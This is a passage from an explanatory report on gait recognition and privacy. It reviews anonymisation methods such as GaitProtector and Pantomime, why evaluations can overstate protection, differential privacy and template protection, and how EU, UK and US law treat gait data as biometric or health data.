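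*StablePrivacy* (2026) presents a newer program than DeepPrivacy2 and compares the two on the MARS video dataset. An existing gait recogniser had a rank-1 accuracy of 24.7% on the original footage, 15.0% on footage altered by DeepPrivacy2 and 13.0% on footage altered by the new program. The recogniser was weak even on the original footage, so a better one might identify considerably more people in the altered footage.

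For *Privacy Beyond the Face*, researchers in Germany tested whether gait recognition works across original and anonymised recordings. They filmed ten people aged 20 to 35 from a height of 2.8 metres, as a factory camera might. The six scenes included carrying a heavy object, wearing different clothes and walking past a cluttered background. The researchers anonymised every recording with DeepPrivacy2 and estimated the positions of 17 body points in both versions. Between versions, the head points shifted by less than five pixels on average, and the hip, knee and ankle points by five to nine.

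They then trained one encoder on skeletons from the original videos and another on skeletons from the anonymised ones, and tested each on both kinds. For people not in the training data, accuracy was between 83% and 95% in every combination. The encoder trained on original recordings was only 2 to 6 percentage points less accurate on anonymised recordings, and the encoder trained on anonymised recordings was about 2 to 7 points more accurate on the originals.

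The researchers trained on seven of the ten people, so these tests apparently involved only three, and guessing would be right a third of the time. When they tested all ten together in new situations, accuracy was between 69% and 81%. They attribute the drop to the combination of unfamiliar people and scenes, but having more people to choose from may be enough to explain it.

The tests also seem to have compared anonymised probes with an anonymised gallery, and original probes with an original one. They therefore show that an encoder trained on ordinary footage can distinguish people in anonymised footage. They do not directly measure how often an anonymised walk could be matched to the same person's named, original footage, as an employer searching a hospital's data would need to do. The researchers also did not test how well the anonymised videos worked for any factory task.

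### Moving one person's walk towards another's

*GaitProtector* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that alters the walk itself. The method takes a silhouette video of the person to protect (the source) and one of another person (the target). It changes the source's walk until recognition software scores it as less similar to the source and more similar to the target.

The program uses a video diffusion model, which generates video by removing noise in small steps. It converts the source's silhouettes into the model's internal numbers, adds a little noise, and adjusts the numbers 50 times before turning them back into silhouettes. Each adjustment aims to lower

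*L* = 1.5 × (1 − cos(*p*, *t*)) + 0.1 × cos(*p*, *s*)

where *p*, *t* and *s* are the embeddings of the protected walk, the target and the source. The first term falls as the protected walk becomes more like the target's, and the second falls as it becomes less like the source's. The diffusion model helps to keep the result looking like a person walking.

Duan and colleagues used 15 people as sources and two as targets, all from CASIA-B, a dataset of 124 people filmed from 11 angles. They used two recognition programs to guide the changes and a third, trained on different data, to try to identify people from the result. They rotated the programs so that each of the three served once as the test. To measure usefulness, they checked how well a classifier could still assess spinal curvature on Scoliosis1K, a dataset of more than 1,000 people. The table compares GaitProtector with a version that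 has no target and with a simpler method that edits the silhouette's edge directly.

| Method | Rank-1 accuracy, average of three programs | Matched to the target | Scoliosis classifier correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.2% | – | 91.4% |
| GaitProtector | 20.0% | 47.5% | 74.2% |
| GaitProtector without a target | 7.8% | 0% | Not reported |
| Editing the edge directly | 5.0% | 30.3% | 59.3% |

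The fall from 89.6% to 15.0% in the study's summary is the result for one program; another still identified 31.7% of the protected walks. Editing the edge hid identity much better than GaitProtector did, but damaged the medical information more. Even with GaitProtector, the classifier's error rate tripled from 8.6% to 25.8%, which would be hard to accept in a screening programme.

Some trace of the original recordings also remained in the protected scoliosis data. When the researchers used a protected walk to search about 780 recordings, its original had a median rank of about 220. With no trace left, the median would have been about 390.

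Nearly half the protected walks matched the target. If the target is a real person, a search for a suspect could therefore lead to someone who was never in the footage. Duan and colleagues recommend using artificial targets or people who have agreed to be targets.

GaitProtector was also tested against an observer who converts every pixel back to pure black or white to remove faint grey changes that might confuse recognition software. The figures in the table already allow for this. The recognition programs were not retrained on protected walks, so it is unknown how well GaitProtector would resist an observer who retrained them.

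### Why tests flatter a method

A hypothetical example shows how much retraining can matter. A company anonymises recordings of four people by changing each person's arm swing from *s* degrees to 58 − *s*. An observer has an older, unaltered recording of each person, labelled with their name.

| Person | Named recording | New recording | New recording as shared | Closest unaltered named recording | Closest named recording after the same change |
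|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20° | 21° | 37° | David (38°) | Anna (38°) |
| Ben | 26° | 25° | 33° | Clara (32°) | Ben (32°) |
| Clara | 32° | 33° | 25° | Ben (26°) | Clara (26°) |
| David | 38° | 37° | 21° | Anna (20°) | David (20°) |

The company could report an identification rate of 0%, because an observer who compares the shared recordings with the unaltered named ones gets every match wrong. But the company's method has removed no identifying information, so an observer who first applies it to the named recordings gets every match right.

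Hanisch, Todt and colleagues (2023), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, found the same pattern in real walks. They altered motion-capture recordings of 57 people by keeping only the legs or the head, adding noise, or keeping only the changes between poses. A recogniser trained on unaltered walks did no better than chance against any of these methods, while one trained on altered walks usually did better than chance. Keeping only the legs, for instance, seemed to give complete protection against the first recogniser, but a classifier trained on legs alone had identified everyone in the earlier experiment on the same recordings.

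They consider the better-informed observer realistic, because anonymisation methods usually become known and anyone can then apply them to their own named recordings. The gap is also large for voices. The 2025 review describes a test of several voice anonymisation methods in which an observer unaware of the method had an equal error rate of up to 50%, no better than guessing. The highest rate for an observer who knew the method and its settings was 11%.

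Testing an anonymization method against a single recognition program can also make the method look more effective than it is. Hanisch and colleagues (2023) found that the program that best recognized people from unaltered walks was not always the best on altered ones. Training data also mattered for light and medium noise, where one program did best when only a quarter of its training walks were noisy.

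Large test groups also make anonymisation look more effective, because they contain more people with similar gaits. The researchers therefore recommend also testing it on small groups of people who are easy to tell apart. For example, an employer could use age and sex to narrow a hospital's data to eight patients before trying to identify one by gait.

The strongest noise kept identification close to chance even after retraining. The researchers did not measure whether those walks were still of any use.

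### Changing a walk inside a movement model

Hanisch's doctoral thesis, *Building and Evaluating Anonymizations for Human Motions* (2026), tested a method called Pantomime against retrained software and also measured usefulness. Pantomime fits the positions of joints or markers to a standard digital body. It discards the person's build, their path through space and the direction they face, because each could identify people. In one test on the 57 walkers, the path alone was enough to identify the person in every walk.

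A model trained on many human movements then turns each remaining pose into a list of numbers, *z*<sub>*t*</sub>, where *t* is the moment in the recording. Pantomime replaces this list with

*a*<sub>*t*</sub> = *z*<sub>*t*</sub> + *γp*

where *p* is a list of random numbers and *γ* sets the strength of the noise. The model turns the result back into a pose. Because it has learned which poses are plausible, the altered body still looks human. Pantomime uses the same *p* throughout a recording. New noise for every pose would make the figure shake, and an observer could separate the shaking from the smooth movement beneath.

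Before anonymisation, the recogniser was right 96% of the time for the 57 walkers and 83% of the time for a second group of 50 people, who also stood up from a chair. Hanisch increased the noise until a retrained recogniser was right only about 10% or 20% of the time. In an online study, 224 people rated how natural the movements looked. With the better of two movement models, they rated the 57 walkers' movements as natural and the second group's as intermediate. When Hanisch added noise directly to the joint positions to reach the same level of protection, the movements looked close to "very unnatural".

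This is stronger evidence than most methods have, but a 10% identification rate among 50 people is still five times better than guessing. Hanisch also used only one kind of classifier, although the 2023 study recommends several. A movement can look natural and still be medically misleading, so Pantomime suits a game or virtual meeting better than a clinic. Fitting about an hour and a half of recordings to the digital body took a week and a half, although adding the noise took only 16 minutes.

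Hanisch concludes that no simple change to gait data prevents identification without drastically reducing the data's usefulness. Changing one part of the body without adjusting the rest makes the movement unrealistic, so an observer can detect the change and work around it. Pantomime shows that useful anonymisation is possible when the whole body changes together. The thesis leaves several problems open, including anonymising movement in real time, doing so on the recording device before anyone else receives the data, and producing believable results in ordinary video.

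### What differential privacy can guarantee

Even a demanding test cannot show that a future program will fail. Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit that holds whatever software an observer uses. It applies to a randomised calculation *M*, such as an average with noise added. For any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of results *S*, it requires

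P(*M*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> × P(*M*(*D*′) in *S*)

When *ε* is 0.1, changing one person's data can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely, so the published result reveals very little about that person.

How much accuracy is lost depends on what the hospital publishes. With Laplace noise, a common choice, the average error is the largest change one person could make to the published figure, divided by *ε*. Suppose a hospital publishes the average walking speed of 1,000 patients, with each speed limited to between 0 and 2 metres per second. One patient can change the average by at most 0.002 metres per second, so with *ε* = 1 the average error is 0.002 metres per second. If the hospital publishes one patient's own speed with the same guarantee, the average error is 2 metres per second, which makes the figure useless. A full recording of a walk contains thousands of numbers,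 and the guarantee would have to cover them all together.

Repeated releases weaken the protection because their *ε* values add up. A watch that sends one protected summary a day with *ε* = 0.1 reaches a total *ε* of 36.5 after a year, and *e*<sup>36.5</sup> is about 7 × 10<sup>15</sup>, too large to be a meaningful limit. Hanisch and colleagues (2025) found that none of the differentially private methods they reviewed could run continuously without eventually losing all protection.

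One suggested variant limits the privacy guarantee to any period of a chosen length. This could hide what someone did in a particular week, but it suits gait less well because a gait signature recurs every week. In eye-tracking research, one method reduced identification almost to chance but also made the data almost useless for their intended task.

### Protecting stored embeddings

A gym that admits members by their gait only needs to check identity, so its problem is simpler than that of a hospital sharing research data. Template protection stores biometric data so that this check still works but a thief learns as little as possible. According to *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates* (2025), the main requirements are that nobody can reconstruct the original biometric data from the stored version, and that the operator can cancel a stolen version and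 issue a new one.

Websites protect passwords by storing a hash, a scrambled version that is hard to reverse. A hash alone does not work for gait, because two walks are never identical and even a tiny difference produces a completely different hash. One gait scheme in the 2025 review therefore combines a hash with an error-correcting code. In this invented example, the gym chooses the secret 10 for Anna and repeats each digit three times to get 111000. It then compares this code with six digits computed from Anna's walk, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree.

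| Step | Digits |
|---|---|
| Secret 10, with each digit repeated | 111 000 |
| Anna's walk on Monday | 101 100 |
| Difference, which the gym stores | 010 100 |
| Anna's walk on Tuesday | 100 100 |
| Difference between Tuesday's walk and the stored digits | 110 000 |

The majority digit is 1 in the first group of three and 0 in the second, which gives back the secret, 10. The gym has also stored the secret's hash, so it can confirm the answer without storing the secret or Anna's walk. If Ben's walk gives 011 010, the same steps produce 01, and the door stays shut. A real secret must be much longer, since a thief could try all four two-digit secrets in an instant.

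Gait varies from day to day, and the code can correct only a limited number of changed digits. The review describes the scheme's false acceptance rate as promising but says that it rejects genuine users too often. If the gym sets the code to correct more digits, false matches become more likely. A thief could then try many strangers' walks until one unlocked Anna's secret, which would also reveal the digits of her walk.

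Gait data can also leak while devices are comparing it. *Gait-Based Privacy Protection for Smart Wearable Devices* (2024) describes a scheme that uses gait for encryption. It arranges two lists of gait features, *w* and *z*, so that a joint calculation gives

|*w* − *z*|² + *ab*

This is the squared distance between the lists plus a term that masks it.

After a theft, the gym can give Anna a new secret, but the thief could still use the old data to recognise her, as with stolen embeddings. Template protection is also of little use in medical research, because researchers need to study the walk itself.

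### Controlling access instead

A hospital that cannot remove identity from the data without ruining them can limit who receives them. It can require researchers to apply for access, forbid them to search for named people or pass the data on, and set a date for deletion. A dishonest researcher or a security breach could still expose the data, but an insurer could not download them the way anyone can download the raw wrist readings from NHANES.

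These restrictions make research harder. *Privacy Beyond the Face* notes that several gait datasets require formal licences that can conflict with companies' rules, and that the holders of some older collections no longer answer requests. The researchers recorded ten volunteers themselves, partly because no public dataset offered unaltered video from a suitable angle.

The hospital could also keep the recordings on its own computers, run researchers' programs there and release only the results. Differential privacy suits this arrangement because averages over many patients need little noise. The hospital would have to check each program's output, because a program could copy a patient's walk into its results. Keeping the recordings would also let the hospital tighten the rules as recognition software improves, which it could not do for copies that people had already downloaded.

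## Gait as biometric data in European and British law

A hospital may limit who receives its gait recordings because the law requires it. In the European Union, the main law is the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which covers all personal data and adds stricter rules for "special categories", which include health data and some biometric data.

Suppose a hospital in an EU country films its patients walking and computes an embedding from each video to study disease. It then sends the embeddings and diagnoses to researchers elsewhere, with codes in place of names. The table shows how the GDPR probably treats each step for one patient, Anna.

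| Step | Personal data? | Biometric data? | Health data? | Special category? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital films Anna | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, as health data |
| It computes an embedding to study disease | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes, as health data |
| It sends the embedding and diagnosis under a code | Yes for the hospital; it depends for the recipient | Disputed | Yes, if personal | Yes, if personal |
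| The recipient searches the data for Anna by gait | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on both grounds |

### When a walk becomes biometric data

Under Article 4(1), personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The hospital knows whom it filmed, so the video qualifies. It is also health data, because Recital 35 includes information collected while providing health care. (Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. They guide its interpretation but are not binding rules.)

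Biometric data have a narrower definition. PANELFIT's *Biometric data* divides the definition in Article 4(14) into four conditions. The data must be personal, result from "specific technical processing", relate to physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and "allow or confirm" a person's unique identification.

An ordinary video of Anna walking fails the second condition. Under Recital 51, photographs likewise become biometric data only when someone processes them by a technical means that allows identification or authentication. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, applied this reasoning to video in guidelines adopted in 2020.

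The embedding meets the first three conditions, since it results from technical processing and gait is a behavioural characteristic. It is less clear whether it allows unique identification. An embedding might pick out Anna among 60 people on the same afternoon but not among 10,000 a year later, and the GDPR sets no minimum accuracy, group size or period for this.

Lawyers can also disagree about whether the definition of biometric data depends on the purpose of the processing. *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, treats data as biometric only if the processing aims at unique identification. On that view, an embedding computed to study disease is not biometric data. The wording of the law fits a broader reading better. Article 4(14) defines biometric data by whether they allow unique identification, and Article 9 adds a separate condition about purpose, which would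 be unnecessary if the definition already contained one.

The hospital can mostly ignore this dispute because its embeddings are health data anyway. The dispute matters more to a factory that computes embeddings to detect falls and does not try to identify who fell.

### Why the purpose matters

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of special categories of data unless one of ten exceptions applies. Biometric data count as a special category only when someone processes them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". Whether Article 9 covers a gait embedding therefore depends on what its holder uses it for.

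| Use of the same embedding | Special category as biometric data? | Special category as health data? |
|---|---|---|
| A gym checks that a member is who they claim to be | Yes | Probably not |
| A shopping centre recognises an unnamed visitor who returns | Yes | Probably not |
| A sports shop picks an advert by stride length and stores nothing | No | No |
| An insurer estimates a customer's risk of diabetes | No | Yes |

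The gym's door involves verification rather than a search, but the words "allow or confirm" in Article 4(14) cover both, and Recital 51 mentions authentication. The shopping centre is a less obvious case because it never learns anyone's name. In its 2020 guidelines, the EDPB took the view that a shop which stores templates to recognise returning visitors is uniquely identifying them, and that Article 9 applies from the start. A shop that only sorts passers-by into groups, such as by age or gender, is not uniquely identifying them. Following someone by gait from a station to a clinic would therefore fall under Article 9 even if the observer never found out who they were.

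A rule based on purpose has a weakness, because the purpose can change while the data stay the same. If the factory that detects falls decides to use its embeddings to check who was late for work, it needs an Article 9 exception from that moment, but an outsider could not tell from the stored embeddings that a stricter rule now applies.

A gym would most likely rely on the exception for explicit consent. Under Recital 42, consent is not free if people have no real choice, so the gym should offer another way to enter, such as a card. Under Recital 43, organisations should not rely on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, so consent is a poor basis for an employer.

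Hospitals have more options because Article 9 has separate exceptions for medical care and for scientific research, although the research exception must rest on EU or national law that includes safeguards. Recital 33 lets patients consent to an area of research when nobody can yet specify every project. Each member state may also add its own conditions for biometric and health data, so a study that is lawful in one may need a different procedure in another. These provisions would not let a hospital use its research embeddings to recognise visitors at the entrance, because that is a new purpose and needs its own exception.

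### When health content is enough

Health data are a special category whatever the purpose of the processing. Article 4(15) covers personal data that reveal information about someone's physical or mental health, and Recital 35 includes disease risk and a person's "physiological or biomedical state", regardless of the source. An insurer that records a named customer's estimated chance of depression as 14% therefore holds health data, even though the customer probably doesn't have depression.

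The gym's position is less certain, because its embeddings contain health information that it has no model to extract.

Two rulings by the EU Court of Justice support treating even these embeddings as health data. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the court held that special categories include data that reveal sensitive facts only indirectly. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicines is health data even when the medicines are only probably for the customer.

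Under the EDPB guidelines, however, footage of someone with glasses or a wheelchair is not automatically special category data. It becomes so when someone uses it to deduce health information. If the mere potential to reveal health information were enough, nearly every video of a person would be health data, since a trained viewer can notice a limp. By the same logic, the gym's embeddings would become health data once the gym or anyone else ran a health model on them. The Court has not ruled on embeddings, and a cautious gym would keep in them only the information needed to operate the door.

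### What changes when the hospital removes the names

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so the hospital and the researchers have a reason to argue that embeddings without names are anonymous. Replacing names with codes is usually only pseudonymisation. Under Article 4(5), data are pseudonymised if nobody can attribute them to a person without additional information that is kept separately.

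Under Recital 26, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the holder or another person is "reasonably likely" to use, including singling the person out. Relevant factors include cost, time, the technology available now and how that technology is developing. The last factor complicates the test for gait because recognition software has improved quickly.

For years, regulators and companies disagreed about whose means of identifying people count when deciding whether data is personal. If the hospital keeps the list that links codes to names, the embeddings could be personal data for everyone or only for the hospital. The EU Court of Justice answered a version of this question on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*.

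The case arose from the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Between Nuance and Caution*, explains that each comment carried a random 33-character code and that Deloitte had no access to the names. Deloitte also could not tell whether a particular comment came from one person or several.

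Some of those who had commented complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them, but a lower EU court annulled that decision in 2023. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025), in *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data*, summarised why it set the lower court's judgment aside:

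- A personal opinion relates to the person who expresses it, so the supervisor did not need to examine the content or effects of each comment.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone. Pseudonymisation can prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, in which case the data are not personal for that recipient.
- The duty to tell people who will receive their data applies when the data are collected and depends on what the original holder knows. It made no difference whether the comments were personal data for Deloitte.

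The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, but its definition of personal data is essentially the same as the GDPR's.

According to Stalla-Bourdillon, a recipient can treat pseudonymised data as anonymous only if it cannot undo the pseudonymisation and the measures also stop it from identifying people in other ways, such as by cross-checking with other data. If nobody can rule out that the recipient has reasonable means of identifying people, the data are personal for that recipient too. The Court accepted that a method of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the risk is in reality insignificant, but it gave no figure for an insignificant risk.

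### Why gait is harder than Deloitte's comments

Deloitte's random codes contained no information about the people they referred to, so they could not identify anyone without the list of names. A gait embedding is derived from the person's own body, so even if the hospital destroyed its list, someone could identify Anna by matching her embedding to a named recording, which is the kind of cross-checking the Court described.

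Whether the data count as anonymous therefore depends on who receives them. A small university group with no named walking recordings, no way to obtain them and a contract that forbids matching might reasonably claim that the embeddings are anonymous in its hands. A smartwatch company with years of named recordings could hardly make that claim if it received raw wrist data from the same hospital. If the hospital put the files online, it would have to consider everyone who might download them, including that company.

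In the largest test with wrist sensors, software matching recordings from different days ranked the right person first in only about 5% of cases. A lawyer for the recipient could argue that such a low risk of re-identification is insignificant, but hospital data usually include age and sex, which would narrow the candidates.

The hospital could strengthen the case for anonymity by sharing the embeddings without the encoder. The recipient would then be unable to turn a new video of Anna into a comparable list of numbers. This protection would be weaker if the hospital used a public encoder, or if the recipient obtained enough matching pairs of videos and embeddings to train a substitute.

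Stalla-Bourdillon criticises the Court for considering only the intended recipient. A careful university group may be unable to identify anyone, but a hacker who steals its files might have recordings of named people to compare them with. Stalla-Bourdillon therefore suggests that recipients may need their own security measures before they can claim the data are anonymous.

The law is also unsettled on requests from people who want to find or delete their own data. Under Article 11, a researcher who can show that they cannot identify the people in a dataset need not answer most such requests, unless the person asking supplies information that makes identification possible. Anna could in principle send a new video of herself walking. If the researcher used it to find her record, that would be good evidence that the data had never been anonymous. Stalla-Bourdillon notes that the Court did not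 explain how anonymous data differ from data covered by this rule, which are still personal.

The embeddings remain personal data for the hospital as long as it can link them to patients, whether or not they are personal data for the recipient. The hospital must have a lawful basis for sharing them and must inform patients of who will receive them.

On 7 July 2026, the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation that take the ruling into account. Under the draft, whether data is anonymous depends on who holds it and what that holder can realistically do, so the same dataset can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Once final, the guidelines will replace a 2014 opinion. The public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*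 (2026).

### Proposals to change the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Under the proposal, as Goodwin (2025) describes it, information would not be personal data for an organisation that lacks means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. The university group in the example could then have relied on legislation instead of a court ruling.

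A draft of the package that leaked that month would have limited the definition of health data to data that directly reveal someone's state of health, but the Commission left this out of the published proposal, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes revisions to GDPR and other digital rules*. This would have been a large change for gait, because an embedding reveals health only through a prediction model and so might have lost its protection as health data.

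The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the new definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the supervisor Wojciech Wiewiórowski warned it would significantly narrow the concept. The member states' governments, meeting as the Council of the EU, agreed their position on 21 October 2026 and kept the existing definition. They want to add wording to clarify pseudonymisation and when someone is identifiable.

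Two other parts of the Council's position could affect gait data. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that governments support a new exception for biometric verification, with added safeguards, which might make verification at the gym's door easier to justify. They also support a definition of scientific research and some exemptions for it.

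None of this is law yet. Negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has its own position. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects it to have one in February 2027. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk and applies alongside the GDPR. Its definition of biometric data, in Article 3(34), resembles the GDPR's but omits the condition that the data allow or confirm unique identification. Read literally, it covers the hospital's embeddings even if they could never identify anyone. However, legislators added an instruction in Recital 14 to interpret the term in light of the GDPR's definition, so it is unclear how the two definitions differ.

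The AI Act's wording is wider because the Act also regulates software that sorts people into categories or infers their emotions, and such software can work without identifying anyone.

Recital 15 of the AI Act describes biometric identification as the automated recognition of human features such as the face, gait, posture and body shape. A system counts as *remote* biometric identification if it identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Gait recognition from street cameras is a clear example. The gym's door falls outside this category because the Act treats verification separately.

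It is less clear whether the definition covers software that follows an unnamed person from camera to camera. That depends on whether recordings stored an hour earlier count as a reference database.

The strictest rule concerns the police. Article 5 prohibits them from using remote biometric identification in real time in publicly accessible places, with three groups of exceptions:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
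- preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes

Even then, national law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it in advance. A search of recorded footage, like the one in Nagpur, falls outside this prohibition but counts as high-risk. Developers and users must therefore meet requirements such as testing and human oversight, and police will generally need authorisation for a targeted search.

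Article 5 also bans software that uses biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. Health is not on that list, so software that infers illness from gait is more likely to be high-risk than prohibited. A separate ban on inferring emotions at work and in schools could apply to gait, but it has exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

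These rules may not apply to the hospital's encoder, since the AI Act excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The exclusion would no longer apply if doctors began to use the encoder to diagnose patients.

An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the requirements. *Digital Omnibus on AI* emphasises that it did not withdraw any rule already in force. These are the main dates for gait recognition:

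| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight prohibitions, including the limits on real-time identification by police |
| 2 December 2026 | Two further prohibitions, which do not concern gait |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including remote biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |

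AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* explains that the new prohibitions concern AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The AI Act's high-risk rules for stand-alone systems were originally due to apply in August 2026. Police forces that search recorded footage by gait now have 16 more months before they must comply.

The GDPR does not cover police investigations, but a separate EU directive allows the police to process biometric data for unique identification only when strictly necessary.

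### British law

The AI Act does not apply to a hospital or police force that operates only in Britain. When the UK left the EU, it kept its own version of the GDPR, the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). Its definition of biometric data and its Article 9 test of purpose follow the EU wording, so a British hospital would reach similar answers about its videos and embeddings. British courts may consider *EDPS v SRB* but do not have to follow it.

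Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already changed the country's research rules so that scientific research includes any research that people could reasonably describe as scientific, whether or not it is commercial. A smartwatch company that studies its customers' gait may therefore find it easier to rely on the research provisions, although safeguards still apply.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, lists gait analysis among behavioural methods of biometric identification, alongside keystroke and signature analysis. Its 2024 guidance on biometric recognition treats both searches and verification as uses of special category data. On the day it published that guidance, the ICO ordered the leisure company Serco Leisure and several associated trusts to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000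 employees. It found that they had not shown why they could not use less intrusive methods, such as cards. An employer who used gait to record attendance would face the same objection.

The ICO has also considered uses of gait that do not identify anyone. In 2022 it warned organisations that software meant to detect emotions from signals including gait, gaze and facial movement was immature and could discriminate.

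The ICO's approach to anonymisation resembles the EU Court's. The ICO asks whether the data are identifiable in the hands of the recipient. Stalla-Bourdillon quotes a limit on this approach, which applies only if the recipient is neither working on the hospital's behalf nor deciding jointly with it how to use the data. A company that the hospital pays to analyse embeddings therefore cannot call them anonymous merely because it never receives the names.

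The ICO also recommends imagining a "motivated intruder", a competent and determined person who wants to identify someone in the data. A realistic test for gait data would give the intruder a publicly available gait recognition program, a video of the patient from social media, and the patient's age and sex. The hospital would learn very little from a test in which the intruder only reads the files.

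### Police use in Britain

No British law deals specifically with police use of gait recognition. The nearest precedent is *Bridges*, a challenge to live facial recognition by South Wales Police. The High Court held in 2019 that the software processed the biometric data of everyone who passed the camera, because it computed a template of each face to compare with the watchlist. A gait search would work the same way, so a police force would have to justify processing the gait of every passer-by.

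In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of the cameras had been unlawful, partly because its policies left officers too much discretion over where to use them and whom to put on the watchlist. Critics argue that the current system leaves each force to write its own rules and the courts to correct them afterwards.

In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework for police use of "biometrics, facial recognition and similar technologies". The wider wording matters for gait because a law limited to faces could push police forces towards less regulated methods. The consultation also considered software that infers emotions or behaviour from how people move. In January 2026 the government announced plans to increase the number of police live facial recognition vans from ten to 50.

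Scotland has a separate commissioner for police biometrics and a broader definition of biometric data. Under the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020, the term includes information about physical or behavioural characteristics that is *capable* of being used to establish someone's identity, alone or with other information. An ordinary police video of a person walking could qualify before any software has processed it, whatever the purpose of the recording. *Scotland's biometrics commissioner calls for new public surveillance strategy* (Liang, 2026) reports that AI analysis of footage and live facial recognition have outgrown the framework for public cameras, which dates from 2011.

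## Gait as biometric data in the United States, China and elsewhere

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. Federal law covers patient records held by hospitals and insurers, while each state decides how to regulate biometric data held by other organisations. Some states define biometric data with a closed list of characteristics that leaves out gait, and others use an open definition with examples, which may include gait. China has a national standard specifically for gait data.

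### Closed lists in Illinois and Texas

The best-known American biometric law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA. It defines a biometric identifier as a "retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry". The definition uses "means" rather than "includes", which indicates that the list is complete. Legislators amended the Act in August 2024 but did not add to the list.

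Before a company collects anything on the list, it must tell the person in writing and obtain a written release. It must destroy the data once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 if the company broke these rules negligently, $5,000 if it did so recklessly or intentionally, or their actual losses if those are higher.

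If a gym negligently scanned the faces of 500 members at the door without a release, the members could claim $500,000 in total under BIPA. Since the 2024 amendment, each member can recover only once, however often the gym scanned them in the same way. If the gym had recognised its members by gait alone, they would probably recover nothing under BIPA.

Of the identifiers listed in BIPA, only hand geometry and face geometry could plausibly cover gait. A typical skeleton model of a walking person marks the position of the wrists, not the shape of the hands. Face geometry matters when a system combines face, body shape and gait. BIPA also covers information "based on" a listed identifier and used to identify someone, so an embedding computed partly from a face scan would probably count, but one computed only from silhouettes would not.

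A lawyer for the gym's members could point out that the legislators justified the Act by observing that people can change a stolen social security number but not a stolen biometric. Gait is nearly as hard to replace. However, the legislators also excluded "physical descriptions such as height, weight, hair color, or eye color", so they did not mean to cover every bodily trait, and a court would probably follow the Act's list.

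Even if Illinois added gait to the list, the Act would still not cover most of a hospital's recordings of its patients, because it excludes information "captured from a patient in a health care setting". In *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that another part of this exclusion can also cover hospital staff. The case concerned nurses who scanned their fingerprints to open medicine cabinets.

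The list in the Texas Legislature's *Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier* is almost identical and also omits gait. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Texas law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Since 1 January 2026, the law has not applied to biometric identifiers used to develop an artificial intelligence system, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. A company could train a fall detector on footage of faces and bodies without the consent this law would otherwise require. As under the GDPR, the stricter rules would apply only once the purpose changed to identifying people.

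### Open definitions that do not mention gait

Virginia's consumer privacy law of 2021 and a separate Texas law of 2023 define biometric data in more open-ended terms. Both list examples such as fingerprints, then add other unique biological patterns or characteristics used to identify a specific individual. It is debatable whether gait is "biological", since neither definition mentions behaviour.

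Both laws also exclude video recordings and data generated from them, so a gait embedding computed from video is not biometric data under either law, but one computed from a watch's acceleration readings might be. The exclusion doesn't reflect the privacy risk, because in the tests described earlier, cameras generally identified people months later at least as well as wrist sensors did.

Since 2021, New York City's biometric data law has required shops to put up a sign if they collect data on any "physiological or biological characteristic" used to identify a customer. A customer sued Amazon in March 2023, alleging that its cashierless shops broke this law because their cameras and sensors measured the size and shape of each shopper's body. Amazon disputed the claims.

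Body shape fits the words "physiological or biological" better than gait does. If a similar case concerned gait recognition, the shop could argue that its software relied on movement, which is behaviour, while the customer could argue that it relied on build. Researchers often can't tell which one a program uses, so a court might find it hard to decide. Most American lawsuits over biometric data have concerned faces, fingerprints and voices, and have not settled such questions.

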